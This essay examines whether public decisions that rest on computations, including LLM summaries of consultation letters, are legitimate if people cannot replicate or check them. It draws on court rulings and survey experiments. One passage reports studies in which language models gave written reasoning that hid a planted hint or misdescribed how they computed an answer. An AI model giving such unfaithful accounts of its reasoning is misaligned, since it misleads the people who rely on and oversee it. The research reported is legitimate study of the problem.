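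Watching a procedure is not always enough to reveal its faults. In December 1969 the United States held a televised lottery to draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials drew capsules containing the 366 possible birthdays, and the army called up men in the order their birthdays came out. In a fair draw, each month's birthdays should come out at position 183.5 on average. January's average was about 201 and December's about 121, because the organisers had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them badly. Statisticians found the fault by analysing the results, and a second draw with equally poor mixing could easily have had the same bias.

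Selection for a real citizens' assembly is harder to check than a draw from a drum of names. Organisers want the members to resemble the population in age, sex, education and so on, but the volunteers usually don't. A computer works out which combinations of volunteers would fit and how to make everyone's chances as equal as possible. Few citizens could follow that calculation. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Bailey Flanigan, Gregory Kehne and Ariel Procaccia suggest that the computer prepare a list of, say, 1,000 possible assemblies. The organisers then pick one by drawing a three-digit number in public with lottery balls. A volunteer who appears in 120 of the assemblies can see that she has a 12% chance, and anyone can check that each assembly has enough women or pensioners. Citizens may not be able to tell whether another list would have been fairer, but they can check what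 matters most to them without repeating the calculation.

Trials are a more difficult comparison, for a reason Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A fair draw has no right answer apart from its result, provided that people actually carry it out. But a criminal defendant either committed the crime or didn't, so even a perfectly conducted trial can reach the wrong verdict. A second jury might also reach a different verdict, and juries in England and the United States deliberate in secret and normally give no reasons. People accept verdicts largely because both sides present their evidence in open court, a judge tells the jurors what law to apply, and a convicted defendant can appeal. This fits Lazar's view that officials can sometimes explain a system instead of each decision it produces.

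The city's summary is more like a jury's verdict than a lottery draw, because the model can misreport what residents wrote. A fair procedure is therefore not enough to make the summary acceptable. If lotteries and juries are legitimate, a process can be legitimate without being replicable. But these examples do not justify relying on an LLM that offers neither a lottery's equal chances nor a jury trial's open evidence and right of appeal.

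### A proof that nobody can survey

In 1976, mathematicians had to decide whether to rely on a computation they could not follow. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring regions must have different colours. They reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations and had a program check each one (Cook, 2026, *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*). The program needed more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, and no person could have worked through all the cases.

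The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could check it from beginning to end. Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians in which a genius called Simon proves many theorems and then begins to justify difficult steps with "Simon says". The others accept these steps because Simon has a good record. Readers of Appel and Haken similarly had to accept the computer's steps without following them.

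Mathematicians did come to accept the theorem. Others simplified the proof, and in 2005 a version of it passed Coq, a program that checks each logical step. Its users have to trust the checker, but not the programs or people that found the proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, says that such checkers are generally stricter than a knowledgeable mathematician, although some of the proofs they approve are unreadable. Cook notes that everyone is now satisfied that the theorem is true, but that nobody has a proof that shows a reader why. So mathematicians have verified the result and have a very good reason to accept it, but they lack the kind of understanding they would like.

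The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone if she does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could never know them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read this as a point about human limits of time, space and mental capacity, not about logic. This may explain how Grossi moves from what people cannot do in practice to what cannot be justified "in principle". If no human being could ever survey a computation, it hardly matters to us that a mind with unlimited time could. But opacity does not depend on whether a computation can be replicated. An LLM's computation is too long for anyone to survey, and it remains just as opaque after an audit office successfully reruns it.

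Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in believing the result of such a process if the process is reliable, meaning that it produces true results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the computation. Scientists can compare a simulation's results with known ones, vary its assumptions, check the track record of similar methods, and consult experts. Creel describes a case in cosmology in which researchers ran the same model with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that the field had not known about. They would not have found these errors by rerunning one package, because it would have repeated its own errors each time.

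### Reliable at what?

Reliability works well as a substitute for surveying when people agree on what a correct answer is. Mathematicians agree, for example, that a single map that needed five colours would refute Appel and Haken. But people often disagree about what would make a public decision correct.

Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a reliable system needs more than good technical performance. The concepts behind it must also be sound, and its results must survive debate among researchers. The paper's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It sorted the faces with about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures.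 Durán still denies that this accuracy justified anyone in believing the network's classifications, because what makes someone a criminal depends on laws, courts and social circumstances, not on facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

A council may have no such community of experts to settle the matter. Suppose that 9,000 of the 20,000 residents clearly support closing the street, 7,000 clearly oppose it and 4,000 are hesitant. If hesitation counts as support, 65% are in favour. If it counts as opposition, 55% are against. If it counts as neither, supporters outnumber opponents but are not a majority. The planning officers could test the LLM on a sample of letters and find that it agrees with their own reading 99% of the time, but the shopkeeper still wouldn't know why the officers' way of reading a hesitant letter was the right one.

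The philosopher David Estlund, whom Binns cites, remarks that even if the Pope had a direct line to God's will, a state could not justly coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Atheists would have no reason of their own to believe that the Pope was reliable. Citizens can have such a reason to trust an LLM if all sides accept the same test of it. If supporters and opponents of the closure agreed on how to read 500 letters, and the model's readings matched theirs on nearly all of them, both sides would have a reason to trust it with the rest. If they can't agree on a test, a high score by one side's standard gives the other no reason to trust the model.

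Lazar makes a similar reply to people who say that accuracy matters more than explanation, usually with medicine in mind. Most patients would prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain, but researchers can test a drug in trials, and a doctor normally wants what the patient wants. When a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a program predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Defendants also have less reason than patients to assume that the people using the program share their interests.

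Lazar has another objection that would apply even to very accurate systems. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope, and happens to do well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. He thinks the same is true of a community that relies on models nobody understands. The comparison fits a model with a good record somewhat less well, since the horoscope reader was merely lucky. People who follow a competent doctor's advice don't seem to lose control of their lives. But they usually know what they want the doctor to achieve, while the residents in the example are still arguing about what they want.

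The council therefore has to give some of its justification before the computation. It could decide in public how to treat hesitant replies, and give its reasons, before anyone has counted them. Residents would then at least have been able to discuss the task that the model performs reliably.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A simpler way to explain the summary might be to ask the LLM why it wrote "most". It would answer at once, in plain English and at whatever length the shopkeeper liked, but the reasons it gave might not be the ones that affected the result. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the reasons that did affect the result.

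In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought it was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other grounds for an answer they would probably not have chosen without the hint.

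An official could exploit this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the council expects strong support. The model might then report strong support and explain its conclusion by quoting from the letters, and the explanation would not reveal what she had done. Someone who ran the prompt many times with and without the sentence could find out how much difference it made.

The explanation can also be wrong when nobody has planted a hint. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of the network's internal features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

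It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that argues for yes both times is finding reasons for an answer it was going to give anyway. By their measure, GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, in only 0.04%. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints and made some hints so complicated that a model could not use them without working through them in writing. In those cases the written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint.

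A model's written reasoning is good evidence of how it reached an answer only if it needed that reasoning to get there. A consultation probably involves both cases. If the model keeps a running tally of the letters, the tally is part of the computation and an auditor can check it. Deciding whether one hesitant letter counts as support is a quick judgment that a model can make without writing anything down, and the reason it gives later may have had no influence. A plausible explanation doesn't show that the reason did, since the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests could argue soundly for contradictory answers.

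People invent reasons too. Lazar replies that institutions can record the procedure an officer followed and the evidence she used, whatever her private motives. Her stated reasons also commit her in later cases. If she tells one resident that she ignored letters from outside the city, the next resident can hold her to it. An LLM's explanation of one output does not commit it to applying the same reasons to the next.

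### What the premise should say

This last difference is the best argument for caring about replication when the decision-maker uses an LLM. When stated reasons are unreliable, people who want to know what a decision depended on have to test the model, which requires that somebody be able to run it. Repeating the original output exactly is less important, because a cryptographic proof can also verify the city's account.

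A more defensible premise would put three conditions on high-stakes decisions that rest on a computation. Officials must state in advance what the computation is supposed to find out, by what standard, and why. Someone independent must be able to verify that officials ran the computation they describe. And people who object, or experts acting for them, must be able to test how the result depends on the input and get a wrong result corrected.

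This standard requires less of officials than Grossi's does, because residents may leave the testing to an auditor they trust, and the auditor may rely on many runs that differ slightly. It is stricter in another way, because a city that let people repeat its exact prompt but not alter it would meet Grossi's standard and fail this one. IMPACT would fail because teachers could not find out what their scores depended on, and Robodebt would fail because the government had no good reason for averaging. A public draw to choose the members of an assembly would pass. A council that used a hosted model would pass only while outsiders could still run that model.

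An auditor could also use the tests to estimate how narrowly the shopkeeper's side lost, which is part of what a vote would have shown her. The auditor could add 200 letters like hers to the pile, then 400, then 600, running the model many times at each step. If the model's output changed from "most" to "about half" at around 600, the estimated margin would be about 600 letters. She would still have no voting rule to campaign against, but she could ask the council why that margin was enough to close her street.

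## What have courts and legislatures required of computations that decide public matters?

Courts have had to decide whether people must accept the results of computations they cannot check. The main cases are about voting machines, statistical formulas and environmental models. All of these are far simpler than an LLM, and none uses chance to produce its output. People could not check the results because in one case a company kept its program secret, in another the government did not publish its assumptions, and in a third the only record of the votes was inside the machine.

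### Votes that only the machine could recount

In the German parliamentary election of 2005, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored each vote on a removable memory module and added up the totals at the end of the day, but kept no separate paper record. Two voters challenged the election. The interior ministry had refused to release the reports of the official tests, citing Nedap's company secrets.

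In the *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, reasoned that the public must be able to monitor elections because they give all later uses of state power their democratic legitimacy. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge, and the court found that the Nedap voting machines did not allow this.

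Officials could reread a voting machine's memory module after the election and get the same totals. The court held that this was not enough, because nobody could tell whether the module had recorded the votes correctly. Suppose 1,000 people voted for party A and 500 for party B, and a faulty program stored every tenth vote for A as a vote for B. Every recount would then show 900 votes for A and 600 for B.

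The court also held that seals, secure storage and official tests of sample machines could not replace checking by citizens. Publishing the source code would not help much either, since only specialists can evaluate code, and they would do so long before anyone votes. The judges were strict partly because one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas someone who wants to falsify paper ballots on a large scale must go to great trouble and will probably be caught.

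The court did not ban voting computers. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check before casting it, and officials could then count the paper by hand. Anybody can follow such a count, which replaces the computer's calculation rather than repeating it. The court was willing to allow exceptions for other constitutional values, as with postal voting, which is hard to monitor but lets more people take part. It did not accept speed as a reason for an exception, because Germany usually has a provisional result within hours anyway.

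Although the court found the machines unconstitutional, it let the election result stand. There was no sign that any machine had miscounted, and the law had been unclear at the time, so the judges gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place. The 2005 election was the last federal election in which voting machines could be used, according to *Voting machines*, a page by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the official who oversees federal elections.

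The judgment concerns parliamentary elections, not consultations, and the shopkeeper could not rely on it against her city. She is better off than the German voters in one respect, because the 20,000 letters exist independently of the LLM and people can read them. But she would have to decide what each hesitant letter meant, whereas the voters needed only to count crosses on paper.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

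The ruling that comes closest to requiring replication is the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS. Roughly, EVAAS compared the average improvement of a teacher's pupils with the Texas average for the same grade or course, and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty.

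A result below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 1.5, a teacher whose pupils fell 2.99 points short of the expected improvement had a result of −1.99, but a shortfall of 3.01 points would have made it −2.01 and put her in the lowest category. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective, but between 20% and 25% of them left in each of the three years to 2014.

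The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). SAS treated its program as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. An expert for the teachers got much more access to the code than a teacher would have had, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's score.

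Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith based his reasoning on the 1982 case *Banks*. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that they had a right to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Smith agreed with the teachers that they needed the same opportunity, because without it they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of scores that could lead to their dismissal.

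The district argued that the constitution does not entitle anyone to replicate a score down to the last decimal point. Smith replied that EVAAS scores had two decimal places and that a difference of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. If the district had given scores of −1.99 and −2.01 the same rating, an approximate replication might have been enough. The same reasoning would apply to an LLM that scored people against a pass mark, since a small difference in score could change who passed.

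Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated according to its own formula, from the right data, with software that worked properly. Whether the score measured good teaching was a separate question, and the teachers lost on it. American courts ask only whether a policy like this has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and under that standard governments may use "blunt tools". The teachers were therefore entitled to check the calculation but not to be given a good reason for using it. This would have been little help to Sarah Bax, the Washington teacher who wanted officials to justify the measure itself.

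The court refused the district's request to dismiss the claim before trial but did not finally decide the claim, and the two sides settled in October 2017 without a trial. According to the union's press release, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

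Smith thought the right remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone, so he did not order the company to reveal its program. On this reasoning, an AI company could keep a hosted model's weights secret, but a school district could not dismiss teachers based on outputs that neither the district nor the teachers could verify.

### A public calculator with missing assumptions

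The Dutch software AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or building project will deposit on protected natural areas. Too much nitrogen damages bogs and heaths, so officials had to use AERIUS to decide whether a project needed a permit and whether it could be granted one. Anyone could use the software on a public website, which also had 190 fact sheets about its data and results. An environmental group challenged permits for livestock farms near the Peel, an area of bogs in the south of the country.

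In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), the Raad van State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, found that decisions made partly by software could be a "black box" to people who want to challenge them. To prevent this, the court required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the programme fully, in good time, in a suitable form and without waiting for a request. Opponents had to be able to assess this material, or have someone assess it for them, and dispute it with reasons. The judges also needed it to decide whether the permits were lawful.

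The missing information could make a large difference to the result. The government expected the average deposit of nitrogen to fall from 1,830 to 1,535 moles per hectare per year between 2012 and 2020. Only 50 of those 295 moles were to come from the programme's own measures, and the other 245 were supposed to come from existing policies and trends. Yet measurements showed that the concentration of ammonia, a major source of nitrogen, had not fallen since 2000, and the documents did not explain how the forecast allowed for this. The government had also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year as a safety margin, but it did not say how much growth it expected, so nobody could work out how large the margin was.

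In *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (2019), the Dutch lawyer Rachid Benhadi lists further gaps. Projects that deposited less than 0.05 moles per hectare per year needed neither a permit nor a notification, but the calculations behind that threshold were missing. AERIUS also assumed that a certain percentage of farms would close, but the basis for that percentage was missing too.

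A resident who entered a farm's details into AERIUS could repeat the official calculation and still not know whether the forecast was realistic. Like Robodebt, the case therefore counts against Grossi's definition of transparency. Similarly, a city that used an LLM and published only the model and prompt would leave out part of what the Dutch court wanted, such as the council's reasons for treating hesitant letters as support.

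Replication did matter in two earlier Dutch cases that Benhadi describes. In 2015 the same court considered a noise study for a ring road in the city of Groningen. The published maps and data lacked the coordinates of the road in the computer model, and the minister admitted that they were not enough for an expert to check the study and, if necessary, reproduce it. She argued that the file was too large to attach to the report and that opponents could have made an appointment to see it. The court answered that she could have published it digitally, or at least said in the report where people could inspect it. Because she had done neither, the court found that she had not prepared the decision with the care that Dutch administrative law requires. It ruled the same way in 2016 on another noise study that nobody could reproduce from the published data.

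Only an expert had to be able to check these studies, whereas in the German case any citizen had to be able to do the checking. If a Dutch court treated an LLM's summary of residents' letters like a noise study, the shopkeeper's expert might be entitled to the letters, the prompt and the exact model, but the shopkeeper would not be entitled to a method that she could follow herself. Disclosing the letters would also raise a much greater privacy problem than disclosing the coordinates of a road.

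In its 2017 ruling, the court gave the ministers a chance to repair the gaps and referred questions about European nature protection law to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2019 the Dutch court stopped officials from basing permits on the programme at all, because it gave permission in advance for pollution that future measures might not offset.

### Algorithms that decide alone

A French law of 2018 allowed public bodies to base decisions about individuals entirely on an algorithm. Opponents argued that officials would be giving up their power to software, especially software that learns and changes its own rules. France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, but it relied on a series of conditions.

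The agency must state that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main characteristics to the person affected. If this would reveal a protected secret, the agency must not base the decision on the algorithm alone. The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which must not rely on the algorithm alone when reconsidering the case. A court may also demand information about the algorithm. The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

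The Council added that the agency must have enough control over the software and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the software handled their case. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

This doesn't clearly rule out LLMs. Most do not change their weights while in use, so they are not self-learning in the sense that worried the Council. But the owner of a hosted model may update it, and an agency that does not know about the update hardly controls the model. The Council also assumed that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria the agency had set in advance. An agency can put rules into a prompt, but it cannot be certain how the model applies them, and it would struggle to give the detailed explanation the Council requires. An agency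 that let an LLM decide alone would therefore take a considerable legal risk in France.

The Council later considered algorithms that only help officials decide. French universities could use them to sort applications, and a law of 2018 limited public access to how they worked. A students' union challenged the law in January 2020, as the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains. The Council let the law stand on condition that each university publish, after the admissions round, the criteria it had used and the extent to which an algorithm had applied them. Rejected applicants would learn the general rules, but the ruling gave them no way to recompute their own ranking.

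### Why a formula is not an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people can demand to know about automated decisions that affect them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice what that phrase meant.

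The court held that the company must explain, concisely and in terms the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different might be. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

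The material needed to replicate an LLM's output would not serve this purpose. An expert could use a file with trillions of weights, a seed and a list of software versions to repeat the calculation, but the customer would learn nothing from them. The court's suggestion is closer to the tests in which an auditor changes the input and runs the model again. Here too, one extra run would show little if the model often gave different answers to the same input.

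The ruling covers public agencies as well as companies, but only where software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The shopkeeper could not use it, because the LLM summarised opinions about a street and did not assess her.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further in one respect, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official has the final say. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include many that assess people for public benefits, jobs, credit or asylum, and some that help judges interpret facts and law, but not a tool that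 only summarises a planning consultation.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate. Providers and users must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are meant to help them identify risks and monitor the system rather than repeat an output, so a log could meet these general requirements without containing everything needed for a bitwise identical rerun, such as the batch size at every step. Six months may also be too short for a dispute that takes years to reach court.

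Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including logging. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people in the ways described above. The Commission did not propose postponing Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unclear how useful it will be before the rules that define those systems take effect.

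### Official rules for LLMs

Rules about LLMs mostly make a person responsible for the result. The judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, says that judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. It says an LLM can help to summarise a long text but advises against using one for legal analysis. Judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a judge who used an LLM to summarise the documents might never have to tell the parties or give them the prompt. The parties get the judge's own reasons and, usually, a chance to appeal.

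An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets rules for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test it before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also let those affected have a human review the decision. None of these measures requires an agency to be able to reproduce a particular output.

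One American judge has openly addressed variation in LLM outputs. In 2024 the appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, which would mean a longer sentence. In a separate opinion agreeing with the court's decision, he described asking three LLMs ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied, but their core was the same. Newsom thought this pattern was roughly what one would expect from asking 30 people, and that it made the answers more credible as evidence of ordinary usage. His opinion is not binding, but in it he treated agreement across repeated runs as evidence, as social scientists have begun to do, and did not require identical text.

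The best-known dispute over an LLM's part in official decisions concerns the US government's cancellation of more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities in 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, reportedly gave ChatGPT short descriptions of projects and asked whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Scholarly organisations and authors sued, arguing that the government was punishing certain viewpoints and that the team had no authority to cancel grants. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional. Both of the plaintiffs' objections would have been just as strong if ChatGPT had given exactly the same answers every time.

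### Does the standard rise with the stakes?

The table compares what each authority required and who had to be able to check it.

| Authority | Who must be able to check | What they must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesverfassungsgericht | Any citizen, without expertise | Whether the machine recorded and counted the votes correctly |
| US District Court for the Southern District of Texas | A teacher who may lose her job | Whether her score follows from the right data and the company's formula |
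| Raad van State | Opponents, their experts and the court | The choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation |
| French Constitutional Council, 2018 | The person concerned and the court | How the algorithm works and how it handled the case |
| EU Court of Justice | The person concerned | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| EU AI Act | The person concerned; for logs, mainly providers, users and regulators | The system's part in the decision; a record of its operation |

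Only the Texas court and the Dutch rulings on noise required anything like replication, and in the Dutch cases an expert could carry it out. The French and EU courts required reasons. The AI Act requires those who use a system to make a decision to give reasons, and it also requires records of how the system operated. The German court required a kind of verification that rerunning the computation could not provide.

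Higher stakes do not always lead to a stricter standard. The strictest rule does apply to electing a parliament, and the customer who was refused a cheap phone contract was entitled only to an explanation. But in 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, even though Loomis could not see how a company's software had calculated it. The court accepted this because the score was not supposed to determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the software's limitations. A prison sentence is more serious than the loss of a teaching job, yet Loomis had less opportunity to check his score than Smith thought the Houston teachers should have.

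How much a decision depends on the computation seems to matter as much as the stakes. A voting machine's total determines who wins. The French conditions of 2018 apply when an algorithm decides alone, and Loomis lost because his judge was free to disregard the score. It also matters whether there is a method that is easier to check. The German court could insist on such a method because people already knew how to count paper ballots. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure good teaching or forecast nitrogen, so the judges in those cases asked for access to the calculation or its assumptions.

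This gives agencies a reason to describe an LLM's output as advice. If an official signs each decision, the agency avoids the rules for fully automated decisions, even if the official almost never disagrees with the model. Houston made a similar argument when it said the EVAAS score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Smith did not believe it, because the district had made low scores an official ground for not renewing contracts and had set a target for how many low-scoring teachers should leave. He found it hard to imagine a hearing officer who felt free to ignore the scores.

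## Do people accept decisions less when they cannot check them?

The judge in the Houston case thought teachers needed a way to check scores that could get them fired. A separate question is whether teachers are more willing to accept scores they can check. Lazar and Manuali's argument depends partly on the answer, because they think the losing side will accept an outcome only if the procedure is fair and transparent. Researchers can test this claim because it is about how people behave.

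Researchers usually study this with survey experiments. They ask respondents to read about a decision, vary some of the details at random, and compare the average ratings.

### Access to the algorithm, or a reason

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested whether access to an algorithm raises people's trust, and separately whether an explanation of its decision does. It used two cases, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and also raised trust in the official involved to some extent. But the effects differed between the two cases, so they may not hold for government decisions in general.

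Access is closer than explanation to what Grossi wants, since nobody can rerun an algorithm without access to it. The result suggests, then, that replication is not what people care about most. However, Fang and colleagues repeated the study in 2025 and found that access also mattered for trust. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, although the effect of explanations held up.

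Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested how different kinds of reasons affect how fair people find a decision. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about three cases: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some respondents were told that a human had made the decisions, and others that a computer had. They all rated fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

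| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The rule, and why it led to this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Respondents rated the computer's decisions about 0.6 points less fair than the official's when the letter gave no reason, and about 0.2 points less fair when it gave a reason specific to the case. None of the letters included a way to check the decision.

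The first row counts against treating acceptance as a sign of good procedure. A statement that an office followed the regulations gives no information about the case, yet it made the decision seem fairer. In the university case, when an official had decided, it increased perceived fairness about as much as a specific reason did. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, similarly found that explanations of any form increased trust. Their second experiment had 1,005 participants. They suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

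A reason that explains nothing may persuade fewer people when more is at stake. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had people ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60% of those waiting agreed to a plain request, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, adding that reason made no difference.

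### Who decides, what is at stake and who loses

Several experiments vary how much of the decision a machine makes. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), showed 572 members of a German volunteer panel the same chart of how the EU divides up its annual budget. One group read that politicians had decided on the budget, another that an AI system had, and a third that politicians had debated and adopted an AI system's proposal. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the process 2.92 on average when politicians decided alone, 2.84 when they worked from the AI's proposal and 2.55 when the AI decided. Acceptance of the budget itself followed the same pattern, at 3.15, 3.12 and 2.67.

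In the version where the AI decided, the EU's Court of Auditors audited the model before the President of the Commission signed the budget. Even with this official check, that version was rated lower than the one where politicians decided. The experiment can't show whether the audit helped, because no version had the AI decide without one.

Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), studied public decisions in the United States, such as which potholes to fill and which prisoners to release on parole. They asked 294 online workers to rate decisions made by software and 305 to rate the same decisions made by people, on a scale from −100 to +100. Decisions by software scored −26 on average when nobody supervised the software or told citizens about it. Telling citizens raised the average to −4, and oversight by a professional raised it to 9. Decisions by people without software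 scored −9, so respondents preferred supervised software to officials working alone. Oversight scored 19 points higher than telling citizens for parole decisions but only 2 points higher for pothole decisions, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

Accuracy mattered as well. For each increase of ten percentage points in the error rate, software lost about 11 points and people lost about 15. But the researchers had told these respondents the error rate, whereas the shopkeeper can find out how often her city's LLM misreads a letter only if somebody checks.

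*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, by the same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, reports nine surveys about decisions by private firms. Each survey had between 384 and 538 American participants, who used the same scale. In one survey, decisions about hiring and insurance scored 47 points lower than decisions about advertisements and music. In another, decisions scored 44 points lower when the result was bad for the person concerned.

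Two of the safeguards they tested, an appeal to a review board and a yearly bias audit by an outside firm, resemble a right to have a decision rerun. The researchers compared both with only telling the person that a computer had decided. In the two surveys that tested safeguards without mentioning any improper reason for the decision, the appeal added 5 and 8 points. The audit took away 3 points in one survey and added 3 in the other.

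Mentioning an appeal seems to have raised scores mainly for decisions with a bad result. These averaged −4 when the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 when it mentioned an appeal, while decisions with a good result averaged 33 with no safeguard and 36 with an appeal. These averages come from separate surveys, so the appeal may not explain the whole difference. Even with an appeal, decisions with a bad result scored well below those with a good one.

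In the surveys about firms, some respondents read that a decision had depended partly on the day of the week. This lowered their ratings of decisions by software by 23 to 35 points, depending on the survey, and of decisions by people by 31 points. Respondents evidently dislike arbitrary decisions whoever makes them. They might react the same way if they learned that an LLM's result for an applicant depended on a random seed or on how busy a server was, but the surveys did not include this question.

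### When AI helps to run a discussion

Respondents in these surveys judged decisions about other people. In a deliberation, people also choose whether to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,850 people in Germany about 12 tasks in online deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and moderating. They showed each person six of the tasks and said that AI would do three, chosen at random, and people would do the other three.

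People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected a worse discussion, even though the task was the same. The difference was smaller among people who thought AI would benefit society and larger among those who worried about its risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. They say this divide does not follow the usual differences in education and income.

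People may not act the way they say they would in a survey. In Greater Cambridge, only about 5% of those who replied refused AI summarising, though this excludes anyone it deterred from replying.

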